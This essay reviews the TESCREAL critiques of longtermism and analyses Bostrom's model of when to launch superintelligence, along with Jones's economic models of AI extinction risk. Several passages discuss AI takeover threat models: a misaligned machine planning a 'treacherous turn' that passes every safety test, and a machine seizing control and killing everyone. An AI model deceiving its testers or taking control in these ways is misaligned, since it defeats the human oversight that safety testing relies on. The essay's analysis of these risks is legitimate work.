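Torres's first essays on longtermism were more about poverty and climate change than about AI. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres asked why Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on existential risk, had said that climate change wouldn't be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". Torres answered that longtermists compare every disaster with the loss of a cosmic future. If the choice were between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001% of the 10²³ people who might one day live in the Virgo Supercluster, someone who considers only the number of people should choose the second group, because it contains 10 billion. Torres feared that such reasoning would give the powerful a "moral excuse" to ignore any disaster from which humanity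 could recover. In *Against longtermism*, published the same year, Torres called longtermism possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, had heard the same reasoning years earlier. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public discussion with Torres, she recalled someone telling her that even a minuscule chance of superintelligence killing everyone made it the most important problem to work on, because so many people might live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous but could ignore it at the time, before people who thought this way were funding the largest AI companies.

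Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle" in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was the first organized transhumanist movement, cosmism adds plans to settle and re-engineer the universe, and rationalism is the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Torres said they needed a shorthand because the same people kept appearing in several of these movements, and that Bostrom had links to nearly all seven.

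The paper traces this family of ideas to twentieth-century eugenicists, some of whom hoped not only to improve the human stock but to create something better than humans. Its abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, also argues that nobody can properly test the safety of a system as poorly defined as artificial general intelligence.

The critics' case is strongest as an account of a movement. Transhumanists set the goal of a posthuman civilization in space. Their successors split into accelerationists, who want AI quickly, and "doomers", who fear it. Torres said the two groups differ mainly in how likely they think AI is to kill everyone. If that is right, the doomers want to stop AI only until it can safely bring about the future both groups want. "Existential risk" would then mean anything that might prevent that future. Campaigners who tell the public that everyone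 will die would be recruiting people to a project those people would reject if they understood it.

The science writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, similarly argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that visions of space settlement and superintelligence let billionaires present endless growth as a moral duty, and that much of what they envision is physically unrealistic. Ketcham, in *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, quotes Becker's description of the future as "a billionaire's digital boot stamping on a human face". If Becker is right about space, the cosmic endowment may be out of reach, but a machine that could never leave the solar system could still kill everyone on Earth. His separate doubts about whether anyone will build superintelligence challenge the warnings more directly.

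### Checking the quotations

The critics repeatedly quote a fairly small set of passages from Bostrom's papers, Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, a forum post Beckstead wrote that year with Peter Singer and Matthew Wage, and Yudkowsky's remarks in interviews and online.

| Passage | Source | What the critics take it to show | What the context adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst disasters in history are "mere ripples" | Bostrom, 2002 | Longtermists trivialize mass death | He was explaining why experience of past disasters prepares people badly for extinction |
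| "A giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind" | Bostrom, *The Future of Humanity* | The collapse of civilization hardly matters | He then suggests viewing both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes" |
| Existential risk is "priority number one, two, three and four" | Bostrom, 2003 | Nothing else matters much | He was describing what follows for standard utilitarians |
| Saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" | Beckstead's thesis | Rich people's lives count for more | He was comparing effects on later generations, "other things being equal" |
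| Billions of painful deaths are "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction" | Singer, Beckstead and Wage, 2013 | People now alive come second | They call the deaths very bad, and Singer seems to have moved away from longtermism since |
| "I would ultimately make that trade-off" | Yudkowsky, to Daniel Faggella | He would sacrifice humanity for better minds | He said this was not the choice that people face |

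Torres often left out context that made a passage less shocking. The words about standard utilitarians matter because Bostrom gave different advice in the same paper to people who count only those now alive. Beckstead's "other things being equal" matters too, because saving a life costs far more in a rich country. If saving one life costs $4,500 and saving another costs $1 million, the second is the better use of money only if it does over 200 times as much good for later generations. As a graduate student, Beckstead was giving thousands of dollars to global poverty charities.

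But the context doesn't make every passage harmless. If effects on the far future matter far more than anything else, then the importance of saving someone depends mostly on what that person will do for later generations, and many people will find this repugnant however carefully Beckstead put it. Bostrom's warning against frittering altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" also means roughly what Torres says it means. Even Singer, who is sympathetic to calculating how to do good, called it harsh language.

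Some of the errors are minor. Torres writes of 10⁵⁴ future conscious beings, where Bostrom had estimated 10⁵⁴ years of life. That is about a hundredth as many lives, but the difference doesn't affect the point. In an interview with Mindplex, Torres said that existential risk was first defined as anything that might prevent a posthuman civilization. Bostrom's 2002 definition doesn't use the word "posthuman", but his list of existential disasters included a permanent failure to become posthuman, so Torres was nearly right in substance.

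*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) begins with an interview in which a journalist asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said yes when pressed, and then talked about transforming the human body. He isn't one of the people whose argument for AI risk is in question, though his hesitation may reveal something about him.

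### What the quotations are evidence of

Even an accurate quotation could be evidence for any of three claims: that a writer hoped for a cosmic future, that this hope led the writer to worry about AI, or that the writer's argument about AI fails without it.

The writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Moravec are good evidence of what they hoped for, and the critics are clearly right about those hopes. The critics also have a good case about Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" and wrote a cosmist manifesto. But the evidence covers only the people who wrote such passages. Globaia, which has turned the 2024 paper into an online guide, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes all of them, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

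To show that the hope caused the worry, a critic would need evidence about the order of events in a writer's life, or a comparison between people with and without the hope. Yudkowsky's case is the best documented, and his cosmic hopes made him eager for superintelligence years before he came to fear it. Those hopes explain why he devoted his life to the subject much better than they explain why he thinks it will kill people.

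The comparison between accelerationists and doomers is awkward for the critics. If both groups want the same future, that wish can't explain why only the doomers are afraid. Some of the people who are afraid also did not come from the movement. In *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (Truthdig, June 2023), Torres regretted that Hinton and Bengio, who had made their careers in mainstream AI research, had "jumped on" the doomers' bandwagon.

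Testing whether the argument depends on cosmic stakes requires removing them and seeing what is left, not examining a writer's hopes or life story. Torres has done something close to this. The June 2023 essay separates a "canonical" sense of existential risk, the loss of a cosmic future, from a "colloquial" one, the death of every human. Torres thought that nobody should care about the canonical kind, but that people should of course care about the colloquial kind if the danger was plausible, since they and their families would die.

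At that time Torres thought nobody had given a believable account of how a machine could kill everyone. Torres argued that if the explanation was that a superintelligence could do things beyond human understanding, people could just as well imagine it doing anything else. Torres had been more worried before. Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* describes an earlier article in which Torres imagined a machine that was told to bring about world peace and launched every nuclear weapon, because dead people can't fight. In that article, Torres asked governments to slow AI research if the researchers wouldn't.

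By October 2025, Torres was worried again about what a superintelligence would do if one were built. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile Truthdig review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Torres agreed with them that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, but doubted that anyone was close to building one. Torres went further than the book by calling for a permanent ban.

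Torres's opinion of the cosmic future was just as low in 2025 as in 2023, so it can't account for the change, which came from a new judgment about what machines could do. The philosopher Rupert Read is a similar case. In *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?*, he finds Torres's attack on longtermism "wholly convincing" but still thinks a proper concern with existential risks is possible.

A long future does seem to be a premise in one of the passages Torres quotes, although that passage is about the losses that preventing the danger might justify, not the danger itself. When someone asked online how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent artificial general intelligence, Yudkowsky replied that enough people should survive to form a viable population, with room to spare, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

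Estimates of the smallest viable human population go up to about 40,000. If AI were certain to kill everyone, a war that left 40,000 survivors would be better than building AI, even for someone who counts only people now alive. But if the chance that AI would spare everybody were more than about one in 200,000, building it would save more of those people in expectation, and almost nobody can be sure the chance is lower than that. To accept Yudkowsky's limit, someone would have to care a great deal about whether humankind continues, and perhaps about reaching the stars as well.

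### Extinctions that don't count

Torres's strongest point is that some writers stretch the word "human", which changes what counts as "extinction". Greaves and MacAskill wrote that they would use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants "with at least comparable moral status", including non-biological ones. If a machine of that kind killed all of us and lived on, humans would not be extinct in their sense. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe has a similar effect, because the death of every human might not count as one if worthy successors survived.

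The October 2025 review distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction.

The difference could matter a lot in practice. Suppose a superintelligence built today has a 50% chance of killing everyone and creating nothing of value, a 30% chance of killing everyone but flourishing itself, and a 20% chance of leaving people alive. A research program then changes the first two figures to 20% and 60%. Existential risk has fallen from 50% to 20%, which the program's sponsors might call a triumph. But the chance that everyone dies is still 80%, so someone who gave money to prevent extinction would have good reason to feel cheated.

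The difference between the two meanings matters only if the successors are worth having, though. The machines in Bostrom's eighth chapter and in Yudkowsky and Soares's book have goals as empty as calculating pi. If one of them killed everyone, that would be human extinction on any of the definitions. Torres accepts this in the journal article and sets aside worthy successors to discuss the kind of machine that most people fear. People who use a wide definition can also still think that the deaths matter. Greaves and MacAskill could call the killing of eight billion people a horrible catastrophe while denying that it was extinction.

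It's also possible to care about every living person without caring whether the species continues in its present form. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, but that "the organism won't be better". In another conversation he described a happy future of "beings of light" and mused that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. Torres reads this as a plan to eliminate our species. In context it sounds more like people choosing to leave, or to become something else, and keeping the planet out of sentiment. The remark about sacrificing humanity is harder to explain away. If Yudkowsky meant it, he would put something ahead of everyone now alive, though he thinks he will never have to choose.

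Torres concludes that our species dies out whether people can control the superintelligence or not, so "the outcome is the same either way". That is hard to reconcile with the view Torres defends in the journal article, that extinction is bad mainly because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On that view, extinction would be as bad as it can be if an uncontrolled machine killed eight billion people next year, but it might not be bad at all if people gradually and freely turned themselves into something else. Torres could reply that the second process wouldn't be free, because far more capable beings would push people aside. That is a serious worry, but it requires an argument about how power would work after superintelligence, which the quotations don't contain.

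### Brennan's reply and the critics' answers

In the best-known reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan grants that the acronym can help outsiders see what opponents have in common. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would notice how much they agreed on, such as voting. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI causes deaths, both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars.

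Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share one of these beliefs as though they held them all. An effective altruist might accept the arguments about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Many people in these circles also talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning refusing to follow an argument all the way to a repugnant conclusion. Some of them work on preventing pandemics and give a fifth of their salary for malaria nets.

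Other defenders concede more. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, thinks many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but that later versions of longtermism by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill avoid those problems. The forum post *Remarks about longtermism* says Torres confuses longtermism with one brand of technological utopianism, but admits that some of its early proponents overemphasized that brand. Greaves and MacAskill's wide definition of "human" suggests that the later versions kept some of this utopianism.

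Brennan also says that the real disagreement is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Someone who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, while someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. That is true if the risk from AI is large, but if it is small, two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about what to work on. Suppose that climate change will kill 100 million people now alive and leave humanity able to recover, while AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. If only present lives count, climate change is about twelve times as bad, but if the 10¹⁶ future lives of Bostrom's lowest estimate count too, AI is about 100,000 times as bad.

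The facts do, however, settle whether AI is dangerous. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that when a book claims we are all going to die, the only question that matters is whether it is right. Joy had likewise judged the reasoning in the Unabomber's passage about machines separately from the man.

Other critics compare AI warnings with religious prophecy. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* describes a pattern in which a prophet warns of a coming event, a time of trials leaves only the worthy, and finally humanity's survival is at stake. Parts of the AI literature do fit this pattern. But scientists who correctly warned of a pandemic before 2020 could also have been described as prophets of tribulation.

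A writer's motives become more relevant when the argument rests on personal judgment. Nobody can check Ord's figure of one in ten against a record of past takeovers, so a reader has to decide how far to trust him. Cosmic hopes could bias such an estimate upward, by making someone exaggerate a danger to what he values most, or downward, by making him too optimistic about the technology that is supposed to deliver it, as they did with the young Yudkowsky.

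Brennan ends by making a similar mistake. Torres called in 2021 for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and Brennan reasonably answers that half of all children used to die before the age of 15 and that premature babies need incubators. But Brennan then says that Torres's whole critique comes from rejecting technological progress, and that this lets everyone else move on to more specific questions. Torres's dislike of economic growth has no bearing on whether Bostrom's definition is misleading, just as Yudkowsky's love of the stars has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

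The critics' main answer is that these ideas matter because powerful people hold them. Torres told Midlane (2025), in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, that the world is full of bizarre and dangerous ideas, and that most aren't worth discussing because the people who hold them have little power. The people who fund and run AI companies have a great deal of power. The Liberati's *Tech and the future part two* (April 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's founders hadn't set it up to make chatbots and silly videos. If the aim of building a superhuman mind came first, the founders' hopes help explain why companies keep pursuing general intelligence when they could build many separate tools that are easier to test.

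This gives policymakers as well as historians a good reason to study the cosmic passages. Torres and MIRI both want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, Torres permanently and MIRI until people know how to build it safely. Anyone negotiating a treaty to stop it would have to specify who decides that the machines are safe, and whether a machine can count as safe if it is expected to replace the people it was supposed to protect.

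## When existing people and future people call for opposite choices

A treaty that stopped superintelligence would also delay any cures it might bring, and about 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only how long and how well people now alive can expect to live, leaving out the future generations that dominated his earlier work. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He had made the same point briefly in 2003 and in *Superintelligence*, but in this working paper he calculates how much risk is worth taking and how long to wait.

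### Why a 97% risk can look worthwhile

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who always faced that risk would live about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years on average. If launching kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

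(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below about 97%.

The limit depends heavily on people expecting to live a very long time after a successful launch. If they could expect only 60 more years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The table applies his formulas to the same now-or-never choice under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% |
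| 60 years instead of 40 | 33% |
| 1,400 years instead of 40, with future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same discount, and life after the launch is twice as good | 72% |
| The same again, for someone moderately averse to risk | 61% |

Discounting makes a large difference because, at 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years today, while 40 years are worth about 18. Risk aversion matters because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

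Anyone who shares Ord's one-in-ten estimate of the risk from unaligned AI would launch in every row of the table. But the only options here are to launch now or never, and most people who want to slow AI down would prefer to launch a safer machine later.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the machine safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom therefore looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. People should launch once the risk has fallen to

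(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

He sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait about nine years, until the risk is 19%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If it falls by 90% a year, they should launch in less than two years, because most of the risk is soon gone.

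Discounting usually lengthens the wait before launch, since it shrinks the reward of a long life more than the loss from dying soon. Risk aversion lengthens it too. The prospect of a better life after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point, because even if that life were 10,000 times better, people would still have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Safety work will probably advance unevenly. Until someone has built the machine, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, because researchers can examine the real system and use its abilities in their work. He then expects about a year of fast progress, followed by diminishing returns. A pause therefore improves safety most just after the machine becomes available. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should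 reach the capability quickly, then wait for some months or a few years before using it widely.

He also adds safety tests. Nobody knows how dangerous the finished machine will be, so he gives equal weight to seven possible risks from 1% to 99%. A machine with a 20% chance of causing disaster fails each test 20% of the time. The average risk before any test is 50%, and a single pass lowers it to about 20%, even without further safety work. People should then launch early if the machine keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, instead of choosing a date in advance.

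This works only if dangerous machines fail tests more often than safe ones. A machine planning the "treacherous turn" that Bostrom described in 2014 would pass every test. Pausing late also works only if people can keep a finished superintelligence under control while they study it, which Vinge doubted.

### One risk, several verdicts

Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and ten more years of safety work would cut this to 10%. A successful launch gives 1,400 years of life to everyone still alive, and until then people die at Bostrom's rate of 1/40 a year.

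If people launch now, they can expect 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. If they wait ten years, about 78% of them live to see the launch, which has a 90% chance of success. That gives 0.78 × 0.9 × 1,400, or about 981 years, plus the nearly nine years that the average person lives during the wait. The total is about 990 years, so launching now is better for people now alive. Even if the wait made the machine perfectly safe, they could expect about 1,099 years, still slightly less than if they launched now.

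Someone who cares most about the continuation of humankind would wait ten years to raise the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. So would someone who holds the total view, because ten years is a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future. Both would change their minds if other dangers had more than about an 11% chance of ending humanity during the wait.

This disagreement can arise without a cosmic future. On these figures, waiting shortens the life of each person now alive by 130 years and raises the chance of later generations by ten percentage points. On the total view, waiting is better if those generations would have at least 1,300 years of life for each person alive today. One more generation as large and as long-lived as the present one would be enough.

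The conclusion that people now alive are better off not waiting is also less secure than it looks. It relies on a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The average person has about 40 years left, but the current death rate is lower than 1/40 because most deaths come late in life. If 7% of people die during the ten-year wait, as seems likely, waiting gives about 1,180 years and becomes the better choice for people now alive too.

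The conflict returns when the risk is as low as 5%, because for people now alive, the deaths during a ten-year wait outweigh any gain in safety.

In the next table, safety progress again halves the risk every ten years. The table also assumes that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and that a successful launch removes them.

| Who has to survive the wait | Yearly risk from other causes | Launch once the AI risk is | Wait, if the risk is 20% now |
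|---|---|---|---|
| A person, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 26% | None |
| A person, at today's death rate | 0.8% | About 9% | About 11 years |
| Humankind | 0.1% | About 1.4% | About 38 years |

The bottom row follows the approach of a 2021 model by Binder, cited by Bostrom, that weighs the danger of the launch against the other dangers that build up during a delay. Every row uses nearly the same rule, but the answers differ because a person is much more likely to die in any given year than humankind is to die out.

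People alive today would also disagree with each other about when to launch. Suppose a 20-year-old has a 99% chance of living another ten years and an 80-year-old has a 40% chance. If waiting those ten years again cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, the 20-year-old can expect about 1,260 years of life and the 80-year-old about 510, while launching now would give each of them an expected 1,120. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward.

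If a life were complete at about seventy, the young would have the most to lose and the date would move back. Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is complete at that age, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged eighty or more. Over two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### The objections and Bostrom's replies

The paper soon reached readers outside AI safety through the economics blog Marginal Revolution, which posted *Optimal timing for superintelligence* in February 2026. The most forceful rejection came from Häggström, a longtime admirer of Bostrom, who called the push for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead!*. He objected that Bostrom left out future generations and counted people's well-being but mostly ignored what they want. He also thought a solid majority of the world's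 population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and pointed out that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

In his 2016 book, Häggström was "extremely uneasy" that politicians might treat Bostrom's calculations about future lives as a guide to policy. Ten years later, he feared they might follow calculations that left future lives out. His point about consent is strong, but it also applies to a ban, because people dying of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured haven't agreed to wait.

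Häggström also accused Bostrom of giving himself a way to deny that he was recommending anything. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he then immediately offers his slogan as a possible practical conclusion, so readers could reasonably take it as advice.

Other readers pointed out that people want their children to have good lives and the world to carry on. Bostrom replied that love for one's children favors waiting, but love for one's parents favors haste. He said the wish for the world to carry on belonged in a separate analysis, which he had put off. He added that he wouldn't argue the person-affecting view was correct, only that it might be part of a more plausible view.

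The reply about parents and children covers only relatives who are already alive. Someone who hopes to have a child in five years may care a great deal about that child's future, but the child doesn't appear in the calculation.

One reader rebuilt the model to see what would change if people gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. People who care only about themselves should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and they can expect to live about 774 years. If they accepted a life expectancy a tenth shorter, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%. In this example, even a fairly modest concern for the future would roughly halve the chance of extinction.

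Another complaint was based on a footnote in which Bostrom says his probability of doom can also stand for the share of people who die. The first calculation would then favor a deal that killed 96% of humanity so that the rest could live 1,400 years. The reader who made the complaint thought almost everyone would find such a deal horrible. Yet the deal seems better than a 96% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have descendants.

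Bostrom answered that the first model shows only which choice raises life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing people at random might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers were the same. The deal would also leave people with extremely unequal lives. These are good reasons to refuse it, but none comes from the calculation. Anyone who accepts them has to agree that a gain in life expectancy alone doesn't justify a launch.

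Many readers doubted the reward. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because it leaves out more radical possibilities such as uploading minds to computers. But a superintelligence that spared people might not give them longer lives, or its owners might not share the treatment. If only one person in ten received it, the average would be 176 years and the limit would still be 77%, although nine people in ten would have risked their lives without receiving it. A machine might also keep people alive in misery, whereas in the model the worst outcome is immediate death.

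Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait, and he calculates the effect of a sudden fall in the death rate. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, so in his main results he effectively assumes it won't happen.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that policy on AI should rest on short-term consequences, because they are the only ones people can predict with any reliability. Someone could use this argument to defend haste, but if a machine killed everyone soon after its launch, that would be a short-term consequence too. A cure for aging seems no easier to predict than a disaster.

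### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones had studied a similar gamble in which the main benefit was greater wealth. He supposes that AI raises growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which he measures with a number called γ.

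| Value of γ | Highest risk worth taking for growth alone | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 (extra consumption loses value slowly) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 (extra consumption loses value very quickly) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, the benefit from consumption is bounded. Even immediate, infinite consumption would then raise the middle figure only from 4.9% to 7.1%. The benefit from longer lives isn't bounded in this way. A lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both make a person more likely to be alive next year, so people can trade one directly against the other. Jones assumes that life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. Bostrom multiplies it by 35, which is the main reason his limit is so much higher.

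Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts people born later, but this doesn't always make the recommended choice more cautious. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on death rates. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

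That result would alarm most people who worry about extinction. It comes from comparing using AI now with never using it. If the same AI could arrive more safely in thirty years, nearly all of those later generations would still get the longer lives, so someone who counted them equally would wait. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends the model to allow pauses for safety work and shows that the case for accepting a high risk is weaker if the economy can grow without advanced AI.

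Jones ends by warning that his calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people would consider the risk of extinction worse, and he says that this view could lead to more cautious limits. The same warning applies to Bostrom's paper.

### Other choices that divide the views

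Suppose a government can remove either a 10% chance that AI kills 97% of humanity or a 1% chance that it kills everyone. Removing the 10% risk saves about 795 million present lives in expectation, and removing the 1% risk saves 82 million, so someone who counts only present lives should remove the 10% risk. But a disaster that killed 97% of humanity would leave nearly 250 million people. If they could rebuild, only the other disaster would end humankind, so someone who puts humankind's survival first should remove the 1% risk. On the total view, that is also the better choice, provided that the recovery would be nearly complete.

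**Replacement by flourishing machines.** Suppose engineers must choose between two designs that would serve people equally well if they worked. One has a 40% chance of killing everyone and leaving nothing of value. The other has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but would then create an enormous and happy civilization of machines. People now alive are safer with the first design, and so is humankind. The total view favors the second because it leads to a valuable future whether or not it kills people.

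*Why They Disagree (2025)* collects arguments from debates about AI risk. One is that machines could carry Earth-origin life and the human legacy into space, since they can hibernate and repair themselves. This may comfort someone who cares mainly about the legacy, but it doesn't help the people the machines would kill.

Bostrom notes that people might rationally tolerate even a 100% chance that the machine is misaligned, because such a machine is far from certain to kill everyone. Suppose it takes over, with a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of giving them 1,400 comfortable years. They can expect 700 years, compared with 40 without it, so the calculation favors launching the machine even though humanity is certain to lose control. Someone who cares about self-government could reasonably refuse. On the total view, the answer would depend mostly on what the machine did with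 the rest of the universe.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence (2025)* gives a reason why a selfish machine might leave people alive. The machine can't steal what people haven't produced yet, so if it is patient, it gains more by letting them keep enough to go on working. Rulers who expect to stay in power have a similar reason to tax people instead of plundering them. But this reason holds only if people's work is worth more to the machine than the land and energy they use, which seems doubtful once machines do everything better.

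### Where the views agree

The disagreement about timing largely disappears when the danger is high and safety work is effective. If the risk is 50% now and would fall to 25% in ten years, waiting raises the life expectancy of people now alive from 700 years to about 830, even at Bostrom's death rate. The disagreement also largely disappears when a short pause reduces the risk substantially. If one year of work on the finished machine cut the risk from 20% to 10%, waiting that year would raise the life expectancy of people now alive from 1,120 years to about 1,230.

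Both groups also have reason to spend much more on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million value that US policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. He runs ten million simulations with different assumptions about the danger and how well spending reduces it. In about 65% of them, spending at least 1% of national output each year is worthwhile, even if future generations count for nothing.

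In about a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is zero, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. The average across all the simulations is about 8% of output, and it rises to 18% if people also give weight to future generations equal in number to the present population. People now alive therefore have reason to spend a large amount even if they give no weight to future generations.

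Governments might even pause out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* models rival states and finds that pausing becomes a state's best response once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. This suggests Vinge was too pessimistic about bans, at least if governments believe the danger is high, though the model doesn't show how to convince them.

Many of Bostrom's warnings about badly designed pauses apply whether we count only existing people or future people too. A ban that exempted armies could push research into secret military programs. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, depriving both present and future people of the benefits. He thinks it is less risky for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches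 up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months.

Progress against aging would make the interests of existing and future people more alike. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, without superintelligence, age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to wait fifty years for a much safer superintelligence, because most could expect to be alive when it arrived.
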